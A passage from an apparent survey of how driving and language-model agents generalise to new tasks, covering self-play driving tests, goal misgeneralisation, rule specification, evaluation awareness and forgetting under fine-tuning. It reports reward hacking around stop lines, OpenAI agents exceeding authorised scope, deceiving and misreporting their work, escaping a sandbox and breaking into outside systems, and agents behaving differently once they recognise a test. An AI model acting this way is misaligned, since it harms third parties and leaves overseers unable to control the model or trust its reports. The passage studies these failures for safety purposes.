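These scores are weaker evidence of over-adaptation than the collision rates. The self-play policy scored 22% lower among Intelligent Driver Model cars than among its copies, but the rule-based planner, which never trained with those copies, also scored 17% lower, so much of the drop must come from the traffic being harder to drive in. Replayed recordings are a special case because the recorded cars don't react at all and will drive into a car that is somewhere the original driver was not.

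Both planners did much worse among cautious drivers, who were no easier to handle than aggressive ones. Distelzweig and colleagues found that cars that kept yielding blocked the rule-based planner's way. Testing only against aggressive drivers would not have revealed this drop in performance.

Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they mixed cars from five separate training runs of their adapted Singapore policy. Success was practically the same as when all the cars came from one run. But each run started from imitation of human driving in Boston and penalized departures from it, so the five policies probably behaved similarly. Mixing them is a much milder test than introducing a different kind of driver.

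### Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres

The most impressive figure for self-play comes from Gigaflow, which trained a driving policy for less than $8,000 of computing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives the distance as more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The two figures agree if the cars averaged about 20 km/h.

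Human drivers seem to do much worse. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Gigaflow's distance is almost four times the national figure and about 120 times the San Francisco one.

This comparison doesn't show that Gigaflow is safer than people, because its distance between incidents comes from a self-play test. The other cars drove as it did, and the simulator gave it the positions of nearby vehicles directly. If unfamiliar traffic raised its incident rate tenfold, as it did for the policies in the behaviour benchmark, the distance would fall from 3 million kilometres to 300,000. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published Gigaflow's distance between incidents in mixed traffic.

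Gigaflow has done well in tests with traffic unlike the traffic it trained with. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks*, it collided in 0.43% of recorded Waymo street scenes in which the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The real road layouts were also new to it, because it had trained on synthetic maps. When the testers replayed the human driver's recorded path in the same scenes, 0.61% ended in a collision, because the simulated traffic did not move as the real traffic had. The test therefore can't distinguish a very good driver from an excellent one. Gigaflow also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, but its training maps came from CARLA, so these are less of a test of new roads.

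### What the Tartu policies learned, and which rules they broke

The Estonian researchers tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach using a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, for eight to ten days on one GPU. The better one, a transformer, collided in 2.2% of the recorded Waymo scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate, and the other collided in 4.3%.

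On the main CARLA benchmark, the transformer completed 84% of its routes on average, compared with 97% for Gigaflow. Its driving score, which also accounts for infractions, was 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. It had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow. Running red lights and stop signs explains much of the remaining difference.

The researchers examined 110 of the red-light violations. About 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently, even though the policy's observations of the road and lights were the same. In training, a car lost reward if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

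The other 16% were reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy could pass the red light without a penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Gigaflow's developers seem to have modelled traffic lights in a similar way, but their policy committed very few such violations, and the Estonian researchers could not explain why.

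Training didn't penalize stop-sign violations, partly because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the proper place, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

The researchers also staged tests on the Tartu map itself. These measured whether training had produced normal driving on familiar roads:

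- When the car had to change lanes before a turn, it turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases.
- In 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no collisions. But the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed what happened in only one case.
- When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove past in front of them in 15%.

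The policy seems to have decided who had priority at junctions by watching the other car, with little or no use of the road markings. This works when both cars run the same policy. In CARLA, where the other vehicles don't run that policy, the car sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, and both stopped and never moved again.

A tester who counted only collisions at those 63 junctions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers consider the policy's collision and off-road rates too high for real use anyway. Their tests also gave the policy perfect knowledge of its surroundings, whereas a real car in Tartu would miss vehicles hidden behind walls and sometimes misjudge the ones it detected.

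### What the successful transfers needed

Wang and colleagues more than doubled the Boston policy's success in Singapore without having it imitate recordings of local drivers. The policy practiced for 72 GPU-hours in a simulator that used Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density. They estimated the speed limits and density from recorded Singapore traffic, because their map data lacked posted limits. They expect that road signs and traffic sensors would work as well. Moderate errors in the density made little difference.

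The test was also fairly similar to the training. All the Singapore scenes come from one district, so the policy had trained on the same road network, though with different traffic. The results support adapting a policy to an area with a good map, but the policy had trouble where the map was incomplete. It drove too hesitantly to arrive on time near rows of parked cars, because the map didn't mark kerbside parking, and it drove erratically when it started in an unmapped car park. The success rate also counts a car as successful if it arrives in time, even if it hit something on the way.

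A new policy trained from scratch in the Singapore simulator, with the same reward and the same amount of practice, also reached its goal nearly every time. An owner who only wanted the car to arrive could therefore have trained a new policy instead of re-using the old Boston one. But re-using the old policy made the driving more human-like, especially in how the car accelerated and turned, and that could matter a lot among human drivers.

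Rowe and colleagues changed the sensors instead of the city, moving their network from simple computer drawings, with boxes for vehicles and strips for lanes, to real camera images. They retrained its image-reading part on pairs of a real photograph and a drawing of the same scene, so that it learned to produce the same internal signals from the photograph as from the drawing. When they left out the step that matched those signals directly, the driving score of the simpler of their two networks fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

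In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes with realistic camera images, the better network scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design that had learned from human driving. It did well relative to other methods but completed only about half of each route on average. It scored 67.4 on the easy scenes and 19.1 on the hard ones.

On the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the network trained on human driving did better, scoring 32.5 to the self-play network's 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to drive fast and escape, while their self-play network yielded and got stuck. Across all the scenes, however, the network trained on human driving collided at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play network. An owner who cares mainly about avoiding serious injuries might therefore prefer the self-play network,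 despite its lower score on the extreme scenes.

Photographs paired with drawings are easy to produce from a dataset that already records every vehicle's position, but harder to produce from raw camera footage of a new city. The drawings also leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting, so the planning part was never trained on these conditions.

### Whether more training, or more varied training, helped

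The experiments use different measures, so they can't be ranked exactly by how much performance fell. The 2017 imitation driver's success rate fell by more than half in the new town. Moving between Boston and Singapore reduced performance by a quarter to a third. In new traffic, the self-play policy's score fell by about a fifth in the mildest comparison with the rule-driven cars, but its collisions increased tenfold, which is more worrying for a release decision. Only drivers that had already practised in several kinds of weather performed as well in new weather.

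More practice on the old task helped only a little. Wang and colleagues gave the Boston policy the same self-play training in Boston that their successful policy had received in simulated Singapore. The Boston policy then did somewhat better in Singapore, but its success levelled off far below that of the policy that had practised on the Singapore map.

The evidence for varied training is stronger. When the Tartu researchers first tried their policies in CARLA, the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress, because vehicles there respond differently to the controls. The researchers then varied the steering and acceleration of every training car by up to 10%, without giving the policy the size of the change. After that, the policies could drive in CARLA, though they still sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns, perhaps because their training did not include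 CARLA's maps.

The same researchers also varied the rewards, so that avoiding collisions was the top priority for some training cars and mattered little for others. The cars behaved differently, but the policy still relied too much on other cars cooperating. Versions of one network drove all these cars, so their behaviour may have varied less than it appeared to.

Gigaflow varied its rewards in a similar way, and Distelzweig and colleagues credit this variety for its ability to handle unfamiliar traffic. But Gigaflow also had a larger network and far more practice than the two Tartu networks, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the variety contributed. Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,000 years at 20 km/h, while the Tartu networks had 630 and 57 years. The amount of practice alone isn't decisive, since the Tartu network with 57 years collided half as often in the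 Waymo scenes as the one with 630. Accounts of Gigaflow's training also conflict. Wu and colleagues write that all its vehicles had the same dynamics, while the Tartu researchers write that the vehicles' steering and acceleration differed.

Rowe and colleagues compared training methods more directly by using the same network design each time. In HUGSIM, a network that had only imitated fixed recordings scored 18.6, one that practised by controlling a single car scored 30.1, and one that practised by controlling every car scored 33.2. In their own simulator, driving kept improving with longer self-play, even though the other vehicles in the test replayed human recordings. This seems to contradict the behaviour benchmark, where more self-play did not help in unfamiliar traffic. The likely reason is that their network trained for at most 150 million steps and had not yet matched the teacher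 it imitated, whereas the benchmark's policies had no teacher and had mastered their own traffic long before they reached 100 billion steps.

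## Can an agent stay capable on a new task and still behave wrongly?

Most of the failures described so far were failures of skill, such as cars driving off the road, running out of time or misjudging other drivers. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it to pursue something its owner never intended. This can be worse than incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can get much further before anything stops it. It is also harder to catch, since the agent may have passed every test on its old task.

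### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle new levels. A character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

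The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the right-hand end of the level. The number of coins it collected doesn't show this, because an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who saw only the 59% might have thought the agent was trying to collect coins and was mediocre at it.

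Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent had learned to pursue. It had a policy network, which chose actions, and a value network, which estimated future reward and guided training. The value estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The two networks had learned different wrong goals, so an owner who inspected only the value estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

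### Why 100,000 levels could not separate the two goals

Let $R$ be the reward for getting the coin and $R'$ the same reward for reaching the end of the level. In training, the coin was always at the end, so every policy earned the same under both:

$$J^{R}_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = J^{R'}_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \quad \text{for every training level } \mathcal{M} \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

The reward therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin, and a million more levels of the same kind would not have changed that. Testing the agent on new levels of that kind doesn't reveal which goal it has. With either goal, it could complete 299 of them without a failure, and the tester could then correctly claim a failure rate below 1% on such levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals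 may produce an agent with the wrong one.

The goal the agent learns then depends on which goals its network and training algorithm make easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or give more frequent feedback.

The same ambiguity could arise in driving. Suppose every school bus in the training data stops in the car's own lane. The rules "stop behind a stationary vehicle" and "stop for a bus's signals" then lead to the same behaviour, and their results differ only when a bus stops on the other side of the road.

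In CoinRun, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels. But this remedy required someone to realise first that the coin's position mattered.

### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an unintended failure in an agent that moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. The agent gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

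Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, a failure of skill that lost much less reward.

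These older experiments used small agents, and researchers had set up most of the early examples to produce the failure. They prove that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about their own examples.

### How rare can the informative levels be?

More recent work has asked how much variety training needs. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can cost the agent reward. Suppose these levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, and does so perfectly, then falls short of the best possible average return by at most $\alpha$:

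$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{wrong goal}} \leq \alpha$$

No real training run finds the exact optimum. If training stops within 0.02 of the best return, and the right and wrong goals call for different behavior in only 1% of levels, an agent with entirely the wrong goal can count as fully trained.

In one experiment, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, it kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough. An owner therefore can't rely on a standard percentage, such as the 2% that worked in CoinRun.

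Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between what the agent earns on a level and what the best policy would earn there. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that if the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, its regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of them.

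Regret-based training worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it had the advantage of a separate program that calculated the best possible return for each level. When the method had to estimate that return, one version did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests. If none of the original levels were distinguishing, the method needed an editing tool that could create some. It also needs the reward to be correct in those rare situations. A driving company could meet these conditions for a hazard it knows how to simulate, but the guarantee doesn't extend to situations outside the simulator.

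Other remedies are less developed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents that set themselves intermediate targets would misgeneralise less if a separate component rejected bad targets.

### Old goals can survive new training

Fine-tuning may leave an earlier goal in place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Of these, 96 went through a second stage of training, in which the goal was sometimes the same as in the first. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

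The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back for checking. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second goal had a different colour and shape.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value depends on the weights of its features. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed value. Take a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn, weights start at zero and the fixed value is 4:

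| Stage | Goal | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first stage | Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the second stage | Black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 2 because of its shape. Training adds only the other 2, split between "black" and "cross". If the agent then has to choose between a red ring and a black ring, their values are 2 and 1. In the model, the odds of choosing the red ring are $e^{2-1}$ to 1, so the agent picks it about 73% of the time, even though its most recent training was on a black object.

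The full model has 57 adjustable numbers and lets some features count more than others. It predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives tested. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. The evidence comes from one type of network and one kind of task, finding objects in small mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

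Simple rules don't reliably predict which feature an agent will follow. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the original line only in colour, 89% of the time.

Good results on the new task don't prove that fine-tuning has removed the agent's old goal. A driving policy trained in Boston and fine-tuned for Singapore might keep Boston preferences that only matter in situations the Singapore tests don't include. This is a plausible extrapolation from experiments in mazes, but nobody has demonstrated it in driving.

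### Writing a rule so that a test can check it

The owner can't tell from a high return which goal an agent is pursuing, so they need behavioural expectations precise enough to check. Engineers commonly write these in one of three ways. The examples below all express the rule that a car must not pass a school bus showing its stop signals.

A cost limit counts violations separately from reward. Let $c(s_t, a_t)$ be 1 when the car passes such a bus and 0 otherwise:

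$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq d$$

If $d = 0.001$, the car may commit at most one violation per 1,000 trips on average. This form makes training easier because an algorithm can raise the penalty until the average falls below the limit. But the average is the same whether ten violations happen on one trip or one happens on each of ten trips. The safety budget in *CORE-RL*'s acceptance test avoids this problem by applying to each run separately.

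A reach-and-avoid requirement specifies where the agent must arrive and which states it must never enter on the way. Let $G$ be the set of states at the destination and $X_u$ the set of states in which the car is passing a bus with its signals on:

$$\text{for some } T \leq H: \quad s_T \in G \quad\text{and}\quad s_t \notin X_u \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

A car that waits behind the bus forever fails this requirement because it never arrives. But the requirement applies to one state at a time, and a snapshot of a car beside a bus doesn't show whether the signals came on before or after the car pulled alongside. If the law treats these cases differently, the state has to record which happened first.

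Temporal logic can express the order and timing of events. Let $p$ mean that the car is passing a bus with its signals on, $b$ that such a bus is less than 30 metres ahead, and $h$ that the car is standing still. One version of the rule is

$$\Box\,\neg p \;\wedge\; \Box\big(b \rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 5\,\mathrm{s}}\,(h \;\mathbf{W}\; \neg b)\big)$$

The box means "always", the diamond means "at some point within five seconds", and $h\;\mathbf{W}\;\neg b$ means that the car stays still for as long as $b$ holds. The whole formula means that the car never passes the bus and, within five seconds of coming close to it, stops and waits until the signals go off or the bus moves away.

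Such a formula can easily contain a loophole. Without $\Box\,\neg p$, a car could satisfy the rest by racing past the bus within five seconds, because the bus would then no longer be ahead. The driving policies trained in Tartu used a similar loophole when they drove around the stop line.

A computer can check any of these rules on a recorded run, but the recording has to be accurate. If a car fails to detect the bus, a checker that relies on the car's own record will find no violation.

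### Learning what progress should look like

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses reach-and-avoid tasks to compare how well different training algorithms prepare agents for new tasks. Its "certificate" is a function that gives every state a number, unlike the statistical claims of Schnitzer and colleagues. The number should fall steadily as the agent approaches its goal.

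The tasks form a sequence in which the start, the goal or both move by a fixed step. In one sequence, a simulated car has to drive past an obstacle, and each task shifts its start and goal a little further to the left. For the first few tasks, a planner provides demonstrations, some successful and some ending in a collision. A neural network then learns a function $C(s,i)$ for state $s$ in task $i$. Its training penalises it whenever it breaks one of four conditions:

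- $C$ is zero or higher at safe states.
- Until the agent reaches its goal, $C$ falls by at least $\varepsilon_i$ at each step.
- $C$ is higher at the end of one task than at the start of the next.
- $C$ is negative at unsafe states.

If a demonstration meets these conditions exactly, it must be successful. For example, if $C$ starts at 3 and falls by at least 0.1 per step, it can fall at most 30 times without becoming negative. The car must therefore reach its goal within 30 steps without entering an unsafe state. This proof covers only the demonstrations, which the planner had already labelled as successes or failures.

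Subramanian and colleagues evaluate a new agent by running it on later tasks in the sequence. Its violation percentage is the share of states in the run at which it breaks a condition. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation, so a car that hits the obstacle at step 10 of a 30-step run has a violation percentage of at least 67%.

One study compared ten algorithms on a car and two robot arms. The car's agents trained on 5 tasks and were tested on 15 new ones, while the arms' agents trained on 4 and were tested on 6. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Standard algorithms did badly throughout. Two algorithms designed for generalisation, GenRL and VariBAD, had consistently low violation rates when there were no obstacles. With obstacles, most algorithms did badly, and some runs had violation rates above 90%.

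The agreement between violations and failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because every step after a collision counts as a violation, which guarantees some of the agreement. The certificate network is also applied to tasks for which it had no demonstrations, so a violation could be the network's error rather than the agent's. The tester still has to run the agent on the new tasks, and could simply count successes instead. The method's main advantage is that it can show where in a run an agent stopped making progress. The tasks in the experiments also had no randomness and followed a regular pattern, so extrapolating between them is much easier than extrapolating from one city to another.

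### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authorisation

Once developers release a language-model agent, users give it new tasks every day in no regular sequence, so nobody can list those tasks in advance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward such agents for appearing correct, and that even a small error in the learned goal can affect many later actions. One remedy is to have another model check each reasoning step, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics. Another is to train the agent on written principles, but this hasn't been shown to work on long tasks.

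On all such tasks, the agent should do only what its user has authorised. OpenAI tested this after its agents had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond their authorised targets. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the released product's safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

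Another test gave the opposite ranking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victims depend on) in simulation. A perfect score on one test of staying within scope was therefore poor evidence of how a model would do on another.

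On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests misreported what it had done. Mint adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

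The model had meanwhile become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to stop before a task was complete, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. An agent would score higher on a performance test for getting past an obstacle, even if the obstacle was a missing permission. None of these three accounts gives a failure rate or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

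OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, extended its monitoring, and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Those measures limit what a misbehaving model can do, but they don't show whether the new model stays within its authorised scope more reliably than the one OpenAI shelved.

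### When the agent can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters because a test supports a claim about later use only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical, very capable systems. One does what its designers intended, while the other has a different goal but knows that its operators may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave perfectly in training, so the developer can't tell from the training results which one it has.

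This can be a problem even if the agent isn't scheming. It may have learned to ask permission in tasks that look artificial simply because its training rewarded doing so. It would then be relying on the artificial look, just as the CoinRun agent relied on the coin's fixed position.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence can be lost. Suppose an agent recognises a test with probability $q$ and never misbehaves when it does. When it takes the situation for real, it misbehaves at a rate $f$, which is also its rate in actual use. Testers will then observe a failure rate of $(1-q)f$. If 299 clean runs show that this is below 1%, the claim about actual use is only

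$$f < \frac{1\%}{1-q}$$

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Limit on failures in use after 299 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100%, so no limit |

If the agent recognises 90% of tests, restoring the 1% limit would take about 2,995 clean runs, and if it recognises all of them, no number of runs would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the agent recognises dangerous and harmless tests equally often. If it recognises dangerous ones more often, the true limit is weaker still.

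Testers can make tests more realistic, or check behaviour in actual use, where the agent has no test to recognise. They can also look inside the network for signs that the agent knows its actions are unwanted. Shah and colleagues consider this last approach promising but warn that it might produce a model that also deceives the inspection tools.

### Can a finite list of rules be enough?

Even a test that the agent can't recognise checks only the rules somebody thought to write down, and no finite list seems likely to capture everything an owner wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) supports this concern with a mathematical result from Skalse and colleagues, who call two rewards "unhackable" if a policy can never improve on one while getting worse on the other. If all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a written reward that differs from the true one can be unhackable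 only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent no guidance. More useful pairs exist when the set of possible policies is restricted.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correctly specified reward, as the CoinRun agent did. Shah and colleagues add that training always leaves many background facts unchanged, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that nobody can anticipate which of them will matter.

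These arguments are convincing against using rules to fully define good behaviour, but weaker against using a few rules to exclude the worst outcomes. A limit such as "never hit a pedestrian" only has to identify something unacceptable, not describe good driving, and a tester can check it whatever goal the agent has learned. In the sphere experiment, a limit on accumulated penalties would have stopped the agent after a few wrong spheres, even if nobody had foreseen a misleading guide.

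The CoinRun agent could obey every such rule about monsters and lava and still run past the coin, so the owner also needs a performance expectation, tested under conditions where the likely goals would lead to different behaviour. A tester also has to be able to observe the worst outcomes. This is realistic for a car, whose worst outcomes are mostly physical, but harder for a language-model agent with access to many systems, because whether an action was authorised may depend on what the user meant.

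Some limits are clear even for those agents. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model that was supposed to train without internet access got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI didn't need to know the agent's goal to see that this broke a rule, and its monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes. But the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, whereas a car can injure someone within seconds of breaking a rule.

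## If an agent falls short, can further training or a fallback make it safe to release?

If an agent fails its tests on a new task, its owner can train it further or add a fallback. Both can help a great deal, but further training can undo behaviour that earlier tests had confirmed, and a fallback works only if it takes over in time and can reach a safe state.

### How robots forget old skills

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights to reduce its error on the new data. Unless those data include the old tasks, the training does nothing to preserve the network's old skills. Researchers call the resulting loss of skills catastrophic forgetting.

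*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in two large vision-language-action models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers trained each model on a series of simulated tasks and kept retesting it on the earlier ones. They calculated forgetting for each task as the success rate just after the model had learned it minus the average success rate in all later tests of that task.

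When the researchers trained only on the newest task's data, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. On one set, GR00T lost 75 points on earlier tasks but succeeded about 96% of the time on what were evidently the tasks it had just learned. Testing only the newest task would have missed this loss.

The best remedy was replay, which mixes some recordings of the old tasks into the new training. Keeping about 20% of the old data reduced the drop to 8 points or less, and some old skills improved. With 2%, the large models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and small networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all of them lost nearly all their old skills. Penalizing changes to the weights that had mattered for old tasks hardly helped.

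The large models often regained a lost skill after a few steps of retraining, so they must have kept much of the underlying knowledge. This makes the loss quick to repair, but only if somebody notices it before release.

Training on recordings from physical robots causes the same problem. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when researchers trained a model on one set of real demonstrations after another. It also cites experiments in which robots that learned new tasks by trial and error rather than imitation kept their old skills much better.

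Further training can also remove abilities that nobody thinks of as part of the task. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), the image-and-language model Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. After training on robot movements alone, it scored 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data did not prevent the damage.

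In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that models lose earlier abilities when trained on robot data because that data differs from the text and images they first learned from. They describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, which lets them train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones almost unchanged. An owner who tries this still has to repeat the old tests, since small changes to a network can have large effects on its behavior.

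### Harmless training can weaken safety

Language-model agents can lose safety behaviour even when their new training data contain nothing harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on ordinary programming tasks. Its success on a benchmark of household tasks rose by 33%. On a separate test, it completed 28% more harmful programming requests and refused 17% less often.

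The mechanism is probably that training on thousands of completed tasks makes the agent more likely to begin its answer by doing what the user asked, and a refusal has to begin differently. The researchers found this shift in the probabilities of the first words of the agents' responses to harmful web tasks.

An owner can cause a similar change without any training. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five language models with "skills", which are added guidance for particular kinds of work. Across three benchmarks, skills raised both accuracy on harmless requests and the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The rate of unsafe actions rose for every model on every benchmark, and guidance checked by experts had the same effect. The share of harmful tasks that the agents finished rose by only 6.1 points, so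 counting only finished tasks would have missed part of the change.

It is less clear how often this happens. *DataRx* (2026) disputes what it describes as the conclusion of earlier research, that fine-tuning a model for a harmless task is unlikely to make it harmful by accident. It suggests that the earlier experiments used unusually safe models and small training steps. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) may be evidence on the other side. Its researchers used 144 simulated tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm, for example through careless tool use. They expected later training for helpfulness to weaken safety dramatically, but according to the title, safety training may persist.

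These results may all be correct, because they come from different models, training settings and definitions of safety. An owner can't use the average result to decide whether a particular fine-tuned agent still refuses what it should.

The choice of training examples also affects safety in ways that are hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics reduced safety the most. Filtering the new data for dangerous content would not have removed these examples.

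### Partial freezing and the choice of base model

Partial freezing keeps some of the network's weights fixed and retrains the rest. It seems well suited to a car with a new camera, since the images change but the rules of driving do not. The frozen part computes the same function as before, but it can still produce bad actions if the retrained part sends it the wrong signals.

van Driessel and Francois-Lavet (2021), in *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations*, tested this with a maze whose colours they inverted. One part of the agent, the encoder, turned the picture into a few numbers that represented the agent's position. The other parts predicted what would happen next and how valuable each action was. The researchers froze those parts and retrained only the encoder, which should have learned to give each position its old numbers.

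Transfer failed in 19 of 22 attempts from one trained agent, but in only 1 of 22 from another trained on the same maze. In most of the failures, the encoder swapped the left and right sides of the maze. The predictions still fitted fairly well, so the training error was small and training got stuck there. An owner who watched only the training error could have thought the transfer had worked.

A repeat of the experiment used larger mazes and six base agents. Each agent was transferred with six random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training, for 36 transfers in total. Two base agents appeared to transfer successfully every time, two never did, and at least one gave very different results with different seeds. Overall, the base agent mattered much more than the seed, but a single successful run could still be luck.

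The distance between the old and new agents' internal numbers was a useful warning sign. When the researchers showed the two agents the same maze in its two colour schemes, this distance was about 1.1 after successful transfers and 6.2 after failed ones. Rowe and colleagues went further and trained their new image-reading part to match the old signals directly. Both the measurement and the training need pairs of old and new observations of the same situation.

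### What a copied agent may inherit

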